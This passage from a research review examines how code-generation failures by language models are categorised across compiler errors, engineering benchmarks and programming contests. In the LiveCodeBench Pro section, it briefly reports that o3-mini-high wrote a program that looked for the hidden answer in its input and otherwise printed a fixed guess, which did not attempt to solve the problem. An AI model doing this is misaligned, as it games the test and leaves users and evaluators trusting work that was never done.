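Missing imports and type mismatches account for most of the compilation errors. In a type mismatch, the code uses one kind of value where the language requires another, such as a large-number object in place of an ordinary integer. The table gives the main categories for the plain prompt, as labelled by the classifier and without correction.

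| Share of compilation errors | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 56.6% | 8.1% | 35.5% | 20.5% |
| Type mismatch | 20.3% | 43.0% | 21.9% | 43.4% |
| Undeclared variable | 6.1% | 15.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| Undeclared function | 6.8% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 1.4% |
| Breach of Rust's ownership rules | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| No public class (a Java requirement) | 0.0% | 16.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
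| Number of errors | 6,706 | 3,611 | 6,850 | 12,942 |

C and C++ programs have to import almost everything they use, even the functions for reading input and printing output. Java and Rust make their most common features available automatically, so there are fewer imports to forget.

The models wrote equally many programs in each language and made only slightly more type mismatches in Java than in C++ (1,551 against 1,358). The shares exaggerate the difference (43.0% against 20.3%), mainly because missing imports are so rare in Java. Rust had far more type mismatches, with 5,616.

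The same caution applies to difficulty. Missing imports rose from about 2.6 per hundred programs on the easiest problems to 6.9 on the hardest, after adjusting for the number of problems in each group (796 and 74). Their share of compilation errors fell from 38.9% to 25.7% because other compilation errors increased even faster.

Differences between models were large. In C++, 93.2% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's compilation errors were missing imports (532 of 571), compared with 57.1% for GPT-4.1-mini (198 of 347). Gemini also passed fewer C++ test runs, 57% against GPT-4.1-mini's 68%. Missing imports can explain only part of that gap, because Gemini would have reached only about 64% even if a tool had supplied every missing import and all the repaired programs had then passed.

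GPT-oss-120b, the newest of the seven models, made one missing-import error in more than 8,000 C++ programs. This result is an exception to Nogueira and colleagues' conclusion that all the models often make basic mistakes such as missing imports and simple type errors. Missing imports were the most common C++ error in the study, but they may already be rare in newer models.

Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B are the same size, but the second had extra training on code. It made far fewer errors, of much the same kinds:

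| | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|
| **C++ compilation errors** | 2,486 | 970 |
| Missing import | 53.5% | 55.9% |
| Type mismatch | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Undeclared function | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| **Java crashes** | 924 | 548 |
| Out of bounds | 49.8% | 45.3% |
| Misread input | 26.9% | 27.7% |
| Recursion error | 9.2% | 11.5% |

For this pair of models, the breakdown of errors by category adds little information beyond the total error count. Training on code seems to have reduced most kinds of error by roughly the same proportion, though one pair of models is not enough to establish a rule.

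### What feedback and step-by-step prompting changed

When a program failed, the models from the original benchmark received the compiler's message and tried again. The researchers counted an error as fixed if the new program passed every test, and as partially fixed if the error was gone but the program still failed. Feedback eliminated 80% of missing-import errors, but only 12.4% of the programs with that error then passed every test. For type mismatches, the figures were 66% and 7.8%, and for undeclared variables, they were 76% and 5.3%.

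A missing import is easy to repair, but a program with one is usually wrong in other ways too. Most of these programs would therefore still fail if a tool added the imports automatically.

Crashes were harder to repair than compilation errors. Depending on the category, the new program passed every test in about 4% to 10% of cases for crashes and 5% to 15% for compilation errors. The shares of errors left unfixed can't be compared between the two groups, because a crash counted as unfixed if the new program failed to compile or crashed for any reason.

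The researchers also tested chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers. In C++, compilation errors fell from 6,706 to 5,909, and the share due to missing imports fell from 56.6% to 40.7%. Those figures imply about 1,400 fewer missing imports but about 600 more errors of other kinds. Calls to undeclared functions rose from 454 to about 740, which the researchers link to more complex code. In Java, the prompt had little effect on crashes. Their total rose from 4,051 to 4,090, and no category's share moved by more than 3.5 percentage points.

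### Crashes

The mix of crashes depends even more on the language, because languages differ in which mistakes stop a program. These are again the classifier's uncorrected labels for the plain prompt.

| Share of crashes | C++ | Java | C | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of bounds | 60.0% | 45.5% | 51.1% | 28.1% |
| Numeric overflow | 3.8% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 44.0% |
| Misread input | 4.3% | 25.8% | 1.2% | 22.2% |
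| Out of memory | 10.7% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.5% |
| Recursion error | 8.0% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| Number of crashes | 1,616 | 4,051 | 2,955 | 5,700 |

Numeric overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. Rust's debug mode, which programmers use while testing, checks for this and stops the program. Programs in C, C++ and Java usually continue with a wrong number. The models may well make the same mistake as often in those languages, but there it leads to a wrong output, which the study doesn't count. Nogueira and colleagues see these undetected overflows as a security risk, since attackers can exploit some of them.

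The usual input functions in C and C++ skip spaces and blank lines, so a program written for the wrong input format may read the wrong values and keep running. Java and Rust programs tend to stop with an error in the same situation. A low share of input errors in C is therefore no evidence that models handle input better in C.

Recursion errors, in which a function keeps calling itself until the program runs out of stack space, made up a larger share of Java crashes for the stronger commercial models. The share was 29.9% for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.9% for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The researchers attribute this to the stronger models making fewer errors of other kinds. This explains only part of the difference, because GPT-4.1-mini also made more recursion errors (103 against 72). It may have attempted recursive solutions more often.

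### When a model also writes the categories

In the study of compiler and runtime errors, people wrote the taxonomy and a model applied it. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, used a model for both steps. ErrorMap is their method for deriving categories from any set of failures, and ErrorAtlas is the taxonomy they obtained in January 2026 by applying it to 83 models and 35 datasets. Only four of the datasets test code generation directly, and the rest cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and the use of software tools.

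ErrorMap first examines each failure separately. The judge, GPT-oss-120b, receives the task, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each item, and identifies the first major error. It then writes a short summary and a free-form label, such as "omission of required ingredient list". The prompt has no field for compiler messages or test results, so for code the judge has less information than the classifier for compiler and runtime errors had.

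The second stage resembles the open coding that human labellers use. The model reads a batch of labels and proposes up to 25 categories with definitions, then revises them as it reads more batches. After a final review, it assigns every label to a category. It can repeat the process within each category to produce subcategories.

For ErrorAtlas, the researchers sampled about a tenth of the failures, or roughly 7,000. The analysis took about 7,200 calls to the model and about three hours, and produced 17 main categories. The most common were missing required elements (15.6%), misinterpreted specifications (11.5%) and logical reasoning errors (9.1%). Such broad categories are suited to comparisons across subjects but are of limited use to a programmer, because a forgotten import and an omitted medical detail could both count as missing required elements.

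Ashury-Tahan and colleagues checked the results mainly with a second model, Qwen2.5-72B, which accepted 89% of the analyses of individual failures behind ErrorAtlas. To test the categories, they showed it a failure with two labels, the assigned one and another chosen at random from the taxonomy, and asked which fitted better. It chose the assigned label 92% of the time. This test is much easier than matching human experts' labels exactly, because guessing would score 50% and the random label is often plainly wrong. For example, telling "incomplete reasoning" from "logical reasoning error" is harder than telling either from "unit conversion error".

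They also reworded the prompt for the first stage and compared 100 of the resulting labels with the originals by hand. In 75 cases, the two labels overlapped or differed only in how specific they were. In the other 25, the labels described different errors.

The categories were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the prompt and used a larger sample of 15% of the failures. About 88% of the original categories had a counterpart in the new set. With a smaller model and a 5% sample, only 52% had one. "Factual error", which covers 5.7% of the failures in ErrorAtlas, had no counterpart in that version.

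A taxonomy that changes with each run makes results hard to compare. If factual errors disappear from one year's report to the next, the models may have improved, or the judge may have put the same mistakes in a different category. ErrorAtlas avoids this problem as long as its 17 categories stay fixed, because researchers can assign new failures to them instead of writing new categories. But a fixed list doesn't cover new kinds of error, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues plan to update theirs as models and benchmarks change. To compare results across an update, researchers would have to relabel the old failures under the new categories, which is possible only if someone has kept the original answers.

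## Recording the first failed stage in engineering code

Recording the stage where each attempt failed avoids most of the work of labelling errors. Three benchmarks published in 2026 do this for engineering code, where a program can compile and run but still control a machine incorrectly.

### Three domains and their checks

Programmable logic controllers are industrial computers that run machinery in short repeated cycles called scans. In each scan, the controller reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced CycleBench, a set of 301 tasks in Structured Text, a programming language for these controllers. The study first checks that the model delivered a program, then that the program has the required name, inputs and outputs. The program must then compile, run to the end of every test scenario,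 and match the outputs of a hidden reference program after every scan.

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as heat or pressure vary across space and time, and engineers usually have to solve them approximately by computer. *PDEAgent-Bench* (May 2026) contains 645 such problems. The model writes a solver either in Python, using the DOLFINx or Firedrake library, or in C++, using deal.II. The solver must first run and return a result in the right format. Its error must then be no more than ten times that of the benchmark's baseline solver, or one part in a million if that is larger. Finally, it must take no more than three times as long to run as the baseline.

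High-performance computing runs large calculations on many processor cores or on graphics chips, where small changes to the code can greatly alter the running time. *HPC-Bench* (Cui, Lim and colleagues, 2026) asks models to speed up existing programs by rewriting the part that does most of the computing. The benchmark compares the speeds of the two versions only if the new one compiles, runs without crashing and gives the same output as the original.

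### From checks to a distribution

To build a stage distribution, the grader runs the checks on each attempt in a fixed order, stops at the first failure, and records which check failed. An attempt that fails no checks is a pass. Every attempt gets exactly one outcome, so the shares, including the pass rate, add up to 100%.

In the controller study, five models attempted all 301 tasks with each of four methods, producing 6,020 outcomes. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.2, as available in September 2026. One method was a plain prompt, and the other three were adapted from published methods that use compiler messages to repair code. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

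| First failed check | Outcomes | Share of all outcomes | Attempts that reached the check | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 136 | 2.26% | 6,020 | 2.26% |
| Interface (name, inputs, outputs) | 15 | 0.25% | 5,884 | 0.25% |
| Compilation | 521 | 8.65% | 5,869 | 8.88% |
| Running to the end | 2 | 0.03% | 5,348 | 0.04% |
| Behaviour | 746 | 12.39% | 5,346 | 13.95% |
| None (pass) | 4,600 | 76.41% | | |

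The last column divides the failures at a stage by the attempts that reached it:

conditional failure rate = failures at the stage / attempts that reached the stage

Wrong behaviour accounts for 12.39% of all outcomes, but that total includes 674 attempts that stopped before their behaviour could be tested. Among completed executions, the rate is 746 / 5,346, or about 14.0%.

Subtracting each conditional rate from 1 gives the chance of passing that check, and multiplying these chances gives the pass rate: 0.9774 × 0.9975 × 0.9112 × 0.9996 × 0.8605 = 0.7641. Dividing the pass rate by one of these chances estimates what it would be without that kind of failure. For example, if a tool fixed every compilation error and the repaired programs did as well as the others on the later checks, the pass rate would rise to 0.7641 / 0.9112, or about 84%.

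### What an early failure hides

The 84% figure is probably too high, like the earlier estimate for the invented Model A, because a compilation error hides any mistakes in the program's logic, an effect called masking.

Masking can distort comparisons between models. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested three further models, including Qwen3-Coder-Next. With the plain prompt, 12.3% of GPT-5.5's attempts compiled and then failed, the highest figure of the eight models, compared with 10.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. But 97% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled, compared with only 69% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's. Among the programs that compiled, Qwen3-Coder-Next had the higher failure rate, at 15.4% compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.5. These rates are based on 32 and 37 failures, so the difference may be due to chance.

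Fixing compilation errors can also move failures to a later stage instead of removing them. One of the adapted methods, based on an earlier system called LLM4PLC, plans the program, then uses compiler messages to repair it. Out of 2,408 programs across the eight models, 135 more compiled with this method than with the plain prompt, but five fewer passed.

The conditional rate excludes attempts that never ran, so it can't show how they would have behaved. The rate of wrong behaviour including the 521 programs that failed to compile would be 12.7% if none of them had contained a logic error, and 21.6% if all of them had.

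The true figure is probably above 14%, because programs that do not compile tend to come from harder tasks. With the plain prompt, when the reference program was at most 20 lines long, 91% of the models' programs compiled, and 4% of those then failed. When it was longer than 80 lines, 73% compiled, and 33% of those failed. If the programs that did not compile had otherwise failed as often as compiled programs for tasks of similar length, about 17% of them would have failed, compared with 12% of the programs that did compile. Length is only one aspect of difficulty, so the real gap could be larger.

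A repair experiment by Chen, Hu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had each model write five programs per task and selected the first that passed the initial compiler check. When they let the model try once to repair each program that failed this check, 63 more tasks ended with a program that compiled, but only 42 more ended with a pass. The gain in passes was therefore a third smaller than the gain in compiled programs, whereas only 13% of the programs that compiled without repair failed a later check. The comparison is rough because repair sometimes changed which of the five programs was selected, and a repair can alter the logic as well as the syntax.

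### Equation solvers that run but miss the target

In *PDEAgent-Bench*, the models wrote each solver in one attempt, with no feedback from running it. Pass rates depended on the library as well as the model. The libraries cover different numbers of problems (645, 510 and 313), so part of the difference in pass rates between libraries may come from the problems.

| Pass rate | DOLFINx | Firedrake | deal.II |
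|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

For most combinations of model and library, solvers failed most often at the execution check, either by crashing or by returning output in the wrong format. Almost all of DeepSeek V3.2's failures were at this check. Many of the stronger models' solvers passed it but failed a later check. On Firedrake, 40.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solvers ran but were too inaccurate. On deal.II, 35.1% of Gemini's solvers and 24.3% of Opus 4.7's were accurate but too slow.

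Including those too slow to pass, 67.4% of Gemini's deal.II solvers and 52.4% of Opus 4.7's were accurate. About half of each model's accurate solvers were too slow. For an engineer who can wait for an answer, the models differ in accuracy by 15 percentage points, although their pass rates differ by only four.

*PDEAgent-Bench* concludes that weaker models mainly fail to produce code that runs, while stronger ones increasingly fail on accuracy and speed. This is partly because a solver has to run before its accuracy can be tested, so a model whose code seldom runs will record few accuracy failures, however poor its mathematics. The conclusion therefore doesn't mean that stronger models are worse at the numerical part. *PDEAgent-Bench* allows a fairer comparison by calculating its accuracy and runtime pass rates only from the solvers that reached each check. For a model such as DeepSeek V3.2,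 however, these rates are based on very few solvers.

An early failure can also come from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its actions. GPT-5.4 passed 46.0% of the DOLFINx problems when it wrote the solver directly, but 3.7% inside a harness called Mini-SWE, where nearly all its attempts failed the execution check. In that test, the harness could not use the results of running the code to repair it. *AutoPDE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed such repairs on a 191-problem version of the benchmark, where the older GPT-5.1 passed 38.2% of problems inside Mini-SWE, compared with 21.5% when it wrote each solver in one go.

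These solvers divide space into small cells, and smaller cells usually reduce the error but take longer to compute, so the choice of cell size can determine whether a solver fails on accuracy or on time. In one worked example from *PDEAgent-Bench*, a solver by Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded the error limit by 10% after using 2 of the 31 seconds allowed. In another, Gemini's solver was 35 times more accurate than required but took 7.5 seconds against a limit of 4.8. The grader recorded the first as an accuracy failure and the second as a time failure, though different cell sizes might have let both solvers pass.

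The order of the checks also affects how a failure is classified. A solver that is both inaccurate and slow counts only as inaccurate. One that runs for more than 300 seconds counts as an execution failure, even if its code contains no error.

Dong and colleagues argue that many failures of this kind come from choosing the wrong numerical method, which editing the code line by line won't fix. For example, the conjugate gradient method, a standard way to solve large systems of equations, can fail on the Helmholtz equation for waves. Another example is leaving out the correction terms that some flow problems need. Depending on the problem, a poor method can cause a large error, a slow run or no solution, so the same cause can lead to failure at any of the three stages.

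Their own agent, AutoPDE, must write down its choice of method before coding, and can revise that choice when a solver fails. It passed 54.5% of the problems with both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, while Mini-SWE, the harness it builds on, passed 38.2% and 22.0%, respectively. AutoPDE also has guides to each type of equation and instructions for tuning the solver with trial runs, so the written plan may not explain the whole gain.

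Two further experiments in *PDEAgent-Bench* tested how much of the problem is ordinary programming. In the first, GPT-5.4 received the name of the check its solver had failed, along with any error messages, and had up to two more attempts. Its pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% on DOLFINx, from 38.0% to 43.7% on Firedrake and from 19.2% to 26.8% on deal.II. In the second, Gemini 3.1 Pro received a program skeleton that already contained the library's routine code. This raised its pass rate by only two to four percentage points, so most of its failures had some other cause.

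### What counts as a compilation failure

Cui and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, all released in 2025, and had each model write ten new versions of every program. In the serial setting, the code had to run on one processor core, while in the OpenMP setting it could divide the work among several. The CUDA setting used a smaller set of 22 programs for graphics chips. The percentages in the table are conditional failure rates.

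| First failed check | Serial | OpenMP | CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 249 (9.0%) | 574 (20.8%) | 232 (35.2%) |
| Running without a crash | 50 (2.0%) | 13 (0.6%) | 32 (7.5%) |
| Correct output | 339 (13.8%) | 477 (22.0%) | 140 (35.4%) |
| None | 2,122 | 1,696 | 256 |
| All attempts | 2,760 | 2,760 | 660 |

Wrong outputs make up similar shares of all attempts in OpenMP (17.3%) and CUDA (21.2%). The conditional rates of 22.0% and 35.4% are much further apart because so many CUDA attempts had already failed to compile.

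The hardest programs were again more likely to fail at every stage. In the OpenMP setting, 65% of attempts at the five most complex programs failed to compile or crashed, compared with 21% of all attempts. Of the attempts at these five programs that did run, 37% gave a wrong output, compared with 22% overall.

Cui and colleagues divide compilation failures into three subcategories:

| Compilation failures | Serial | OpenMP | CUDA |
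|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 212 | 462 | 124 |
| Type or declaration error | 17 | 92 | 29 |
| Malformed output | 20 | 20 | 79 |

"Malformed output" describes a problem with the model's reply more than with its code. The model is told to put its code between two markers, followed by an explanation between two others, and the grader compiles whatever it extracts as code. In malformed replies, the extracted text contained the markers themselves or ordinary English, and the compiler rejected it. Such replies make up 34% of the CUDA compilation failures.

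For someone who wants to know how well a model can optimise code, this is hardly a coding failure. Cui and colleagues note that software could clean up such replies afterwards, and a programmer would just copy out the code. For a company that feeds replies straight into an automatic system, the failure is real, because the model did not follow the format stated in the prompt. Even then, how serious it is depends on how well the extraction software handles departures from that format.

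Whether malformed replies count as compilation failures matters mainly for CUDA. Leaving out the 79 malformed replies lowers the compilation failure rate from 35.2% to 26.3%. If all 79 had compiled and been correct as often as the other compiled programs, the share of correct attempts would have risen from 38.8% to about 46%. In the other two settings, the same adjustment adds less than one percentage point. A separate format check before compilation would let readers decide how to count these replies. The controller study has a similar delivery check, which separates missing programs from those the compiler rejects.

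For genuine compilation errors, the grader still has to decide which message to count, because one mistake can produce many. If a variable's name is misspelled where it is declared, for example, the compiler may reject every line that uses the variable. Counting every message would give that program far more weight than one with an isolated error. When Chen, Hu and colleagues sorted the 146 compilation failures that their five main models produced with the plain prompt, they used only the first message for each program.

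Malformed statements were the most common category (28%), followed by malformed declarations (25%). Incompatible types, malformed expressions and invalid references to variables each made up 14%. The researchers call these categories symptoms, because an error message marks the point where the compiler could not continue, and the mistake may be elsewhere. For example, if a program lacks the line that closes an "if" block, the compiler may report an error in a correct statement further down.

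Using only the first message also masks errors within the compilation stage. Compilers normally check a program's grammar before its types, so a program with both kinds of error usually counts as a grammar failure. These shares are therefore not comparable with those in *Unreliable in Practice?*, which could give one program several labels.

### Where the last check draws the line

A benchmark's last check determines what counts as a pass. In *HPC-Bench*, a correct program passes even if it is slower than the original, whereas *PDEAgent-Bench* fails a solver that is too slow. Adding a speed requirement would make a large difference in *HPC-Bench*'s OpenMP setting, where 61.4% of attempts were correct. With 16 threads, the average chance that at least one of three attempts was both correct and no slower than the original was 0.36 at best, and 0.27 for Qwen3-Coder. Many of the programs finish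 within milliseconds, and splitting such a small job among several cores takes longer than running it on one.

For controllers, the result depends on how often the grader checks the outputs. One task is to program a shift register, a row of four stored bits in which each bit takes its neighbour's previous value. GPT-4o's program updated the bits in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four. Its outputs were wrong at scans 12 and 13, and a reset at scan 14 made them match the reference again. The program compiled and its final outputs were correct, but on a real machine the controller would already have sent the wrong signals.

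Such temporary errors were common. With the plain prompt, 157 of the five models' 1,505 programs ran to the end but behaved wrongly. Checking only the final scan of each scenario would have missed 98 of them and raised the apparent pass rate from 79.5% to 86.1%. Checking every fifth scan, plus the first and last, would have missed 34.

The stage record shows only that these 157 programs behaved incorrectly, so a reviewer read the code and gave each one a main category. Errors in updating the outputs were the most common (27%), followed by arithmetic or boundary errors (22%) and errors in timing or in the order of calls (16%). Three programs failed only because of small numerical differences, since the benchmark requires an exact match.

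A second annotator independently labelled 40 of the failures and agreed with the reviewer on 33 (kappa = 0.78). Six of the seven disagreements were between the output-update category and a more specific one. Output-update is the category closest to a symptom, because a mistake in timing or stored values also appears as a wrong output.

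## Separating the algorithm from the code in programming contests

To solve a contest problem, a model needs a correct algorithm that runs within the time and memory limits, and code that implements it correctly. The verdict "wrong answer" means only that the program finished and printed incorrect output, which can result from an error in either the algorithm or the code.

In one problem from *Idea First, Code Later*, computing and arts students sit in a row of paired seats. Students can move only into an adjacent empty seat, and the program must decide whether every computing student can end up paired with an arts student. DeepSeek R1, a 2025 reasoning model, planned a solution that assumed students could move anywhere. Suppose four seats hold two computing students followed by two arts students. Nobody can move, so the answer is no, but a program that allows free movement prints yes. A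 program with the right algorithm would also print yes if its loop skipped the first student. Both programs get the same verdict, although the first needs a new algorithm and the second only a one-character fix.

Researchers have tried to tell such cases apart by having experts read the failed programs and by giving the model a correct algorithm to see whether its code then passes.

### What contest medallists found in failed programs

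*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a benchmark of 584 problems from Codeforces, a large contest site, and from university and school olympiads. Medallists from international contests read 125 failed submissions by OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 by human contestants with similar ratings. They attributed each failure to either the algorithm (an idea error) or the code (an implementation error).

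| Label | o3-mini | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong algorithmic logic | 87 | 53 |
| Algorithm too slow | 14 | 11 |
| Missed corner case | 4 | 9 |
| **All idea errors** | **105** | **73** |
| Wrong logic in the code | 15 | 40 |
| Syntax error | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong starting value | 0 | 8 |
| Index out of bounds | 2 | 4 |
| Numerical error | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong input or output format | 0 | 4 |
| **All implementation errors** | **24** | **64** |

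The totals exceed 125 because some submissions have more than one label. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o3-mini and the humans had almost the same number of wrong-answer verdicts (91 and 94), but idea errors make up 81% of o3-mini's labels and 53% of the humans'. For wrong algorithmic logic alone, the share of all submissions with that label differs by 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

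Part of the difference may come from how the submissions were produced. Contestants with no workable idea can skip a problem, which leaves no program to label, but o3-mini was prompted to write a program every time.

Unlike o3-mini, contestants could also test their code before submitting it. As a result, 56 of o3-mini's programs (45%) failed the sample inputs, the worked examples in the problem statement, compared with 11 of the humans' (9%). If all 56 failures were idea errors, leaving them out would cut o3-mini's idea labels to about 49, compared with 24 implementation labels. Idea errors would still be its main weakness, but their share would fall to about 67%, much closer to the humans' 53%.

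Zheng and colleagues expect models that can run code to make far fewer of these easily caught mistakes. Such a model can also write a slow but reliable solver to check the fast program's answers, or work through small cases to look for a pattern. A pattern can lead to the algorithm, so running code could reduce idea errors as well as coding errors.

The boundary between idea errors and implementation errors also affects the comparison. The medallists counted a missed corner case as an idea error, though it may be only a forgotten check in otherwise sound code. Counting missed corner cases as implementation errors would barely change o3-mini's profile (101 idea errors and 28 implementation errors), but it would reverse the order for the humans, from 73 idea errors and 64 implementation errors to 64 and 73.

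Some failures fit neither label. In interactive problems, a program exchanges messages with the judging software, and it can fail by stalling the exchange. o3-mini's programs failed this way ten times and the humans' programs twice. On one interactive problem, o3-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, wrote a program that checked whether its input contained the hidden answer and, if not, printed a fixed guess. The program matched the model's description but was not an attempt to solve the problem.

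Zheng and colleagues diagnosed only o3-mini in this detail. From informal checks, they believe that most other models share the pattern. But o4-mini-high, the best model in their tests, made unusually many compilation errors when it had no tools. They suggest that it may have relied on a compiler during training, which would have left less need to learn to write flawless code without one.

The benchmark's original scores are out of date. In June 2025, o4-mini-high solved 53.5% of the medium problems and no model solved any of the hard ones, which Zheng and colleagues took as evidence of a large gap between models and the best humans. o4-mini-high's contest rating was 2116. A year later, Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a page that tracks published scores, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887.

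Contest results have improved just as much. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). In July 2026, another OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved (Understanding AI, *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*, 2026). A system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, where the best human scored 498.27 (Ginsburg, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). These results are totals of problems or points, so they do not show whether the remaining failures are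 still mainly errors in the idea behind the solution.

### Giving the model an expert's plan

An expert who names a root cause implicitly predicts that correcting it would remove the failure. An intervention tests this prediction by correcting the cause and rerunning the task.

In January 2026, *Idea First, Code Later* reported an intervention of this kind with 19 models and 83 problems from seven contests held between 2017 and 2025. Each problem came with its full set of tests and an editorial, a prose explanation of the solution by the problem's author or a tester. Each model wrote three C++ programs per problem, one from the problem alone, one from a plan it had first written itself, and one from the editorial.

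The researchers reason as follows:

1. Without a plan, a program can fail because of its algorithm or its code.
2. The expert's plan supplies a correct algorithm. If the model now passes, it could write the code, and the missing algorithm was the obstacle.
3. If the model still fails, the algorithm is no longer to blame, so the fault lies in the implementation.

The condition with the model's own plan shows whether working from a written plan makes a difference by itself. Comparing its results with those from the expert's plan measures how much better the expert's plan is.

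| Pass rate | No plan | Own plan | Expert's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | 23.2% | 23.1% | 37.7% |
| Easiest third of problems | 41.3% | 43.1% | 59.9% |
| Middle third | 22.2% | 21.6% | 39.1% |
| Hardest third | 8.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5, all problems | 67.5% | 68.7% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5, hardest third | 37.9% | 44.8% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, all problems | 28.9% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

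The difficulty groups rank the problems within each contest by the share of human teams that solved them.

On average, the models' own plans made no difference, but the expert's plans lowered the failure rate from 76.8% without a plan to 62.3%. By the researchers' reasoning, about 19% of the original failures were due to problem-solving, and the other 81% point to implementation. GPT-5's failures fell from 27 problems to 14, so its split was about even.

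The expert's plan removed 32% of failures on the easiest problems, 22% on the middle ones and only 9% on the hardest. Taken literally, this means coding accounts for a larger share of failures as problems get harder.

These percentages are net changes. A plan can also turn a pass into a failure, as it did for Llama-3.3-70B, which solved one problem in the middle third without a plan and none with the expert's plan. Plans may therefore have repaired more failures than the net figures show.

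### Why a model can fail with a correct plan

DeepSeek R1's results show a problem with the third step of the argument. R1 solved 38 problems with its own plans and 36 with the expert's, a difference that could easily be chance. But on the 26 easiest problems, it solved 23 with its own plans and only 17 with the expert's. On at least six problems, R1 wrote a working program from its own plan but failed with the expert's correct plan, so a general inability to implement does not explain those failures.

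Following another author's plan may be a separate skill. A model's own plan is likely to use methods and terms that the model handles well, while the expert's may require a technique it handles less well. The prompt made this problem harder to avoid by requiring the model to follow the plan "exactly", even if the model had a simpler method.

R1 may also have gained from reasoning about each problem twice, once to write the plan and again to write the code. With the expert's plan, it reasoned only when writing the code. But writing a plan first lowered some models' scores. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 41.0% with no plan to 31.3% with its own, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.8% to 45.8%. The researchers suggest that a flawed plan can commit a model to a method it might otherwise have abandoned.

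An expert's plan can also be correct but leave some of the problem-solving to the reader. The experts wrote for contestants who already knew the standard techniques, and their plans were consistently shorter than the models'. For one problem, the expert described a slower method and left the fastest one as an exercise. A model that cannot fill such a gap has failed at problem-solving, but in the experiment this counts as an implementation failure. If the plans for hard problems leave larger gaps, this could be one reason they helped so little.

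A further experiment in *Idea First, Code Later* supports this explanation. Three open models coded from plans written by stronger models, and they always did at least as well as with their own plans. In some pairings, the model did better than it had with the expert's plans, so it solved at least one problem that it had failed with the expert's plan. The stronger model's plan may have been clearer or spelled out more of the code.

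The second step of the argument also has a weakness, because an expert's plan may help with the code as well as the algorithm. For the seating problem, the expert gives a formula for the smallest number of seat pairs needed, which a programmer could translate almost line by line. The expert also warns that many teams had coded an incorrect shortcut. A model that passes after reading this may have lacked the algorithm, or it may have had the right idea and needed help coding it. So some of the failures that disappear when a model is given the plan could be implementation failures.

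Across all three conditions, 91 of 4,731 runs received the verdict "compilation error" and were counted as implementation failures, although the reply contained no C++. The model had declined the problem, stopped after an explanation, or written in another language such as Python. These runs are too few to affect the averages much, but most came from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they affect those two models' results more.

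In a smaller test, the researchers let four open models revise their work up to five times. Revising the code after seeing the contest verdict helped more than revising the plan, which suggests that many programs had repairable coding faults. However, the comparison favours code revision whether the original fault was in the plan or the code. Models revising code learned the real verdict each time and could try the same tests again, while models revising plans had only their own assessment to guide them.

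### Checking the plans directly

The researchers also had an expert check whether the algorithm was right in some of the plans the models wrote before coding. The expert, a medallist in the school olympiad who had competed in the ICPC world finals, labelled 22 plans, one by GPT-5 and one by DeepSeek R1 for each of the 11 problems in one contest. The expert did not know which model had written which plan.

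Fifteen of the 22 plans were correct, and 12 of those led to programs that passed. None of the seven incorrect plans led to a passing program. Five of them used an algorithm that would not solve the problem, and the other two were based on the right idea but were too slow. Only one plan got a crucial detail wrong, by adding a restriction that was not in the problem statement.

A time-limit verdict can be as ambiguous as a wrong-answer verdict, because either the algorithm or its implementation may be too slow. Two of R1's programs ran out of time. One used an algorithm that required too many steps. The other used the same algorithm as the expert, but its code wasted time by converting numbers to text for every check.

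The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to label the plans of all 19 models, giving it the expert's plan for comparison. Its labels for whether the algorithm was correct matched the human annotator's on 18 of the 22 plans (kappa = 0.61). It was much less reliable on how serious an error was (kappa = 0.15 on the seven incorrect plans). Both kappas are uncertain because the samples are so small.

The judge's labels for the full set are still informative, because every model's programs were more likely to pass the tests when the judge considered the plan correct. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match. For most models, the most common fault in the rejected plans was a wrong algorithm. Anthropic's Claude models were an exception, with relatively more plans that were correct but too slow.

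### Whether ideas or code are the greater weakness

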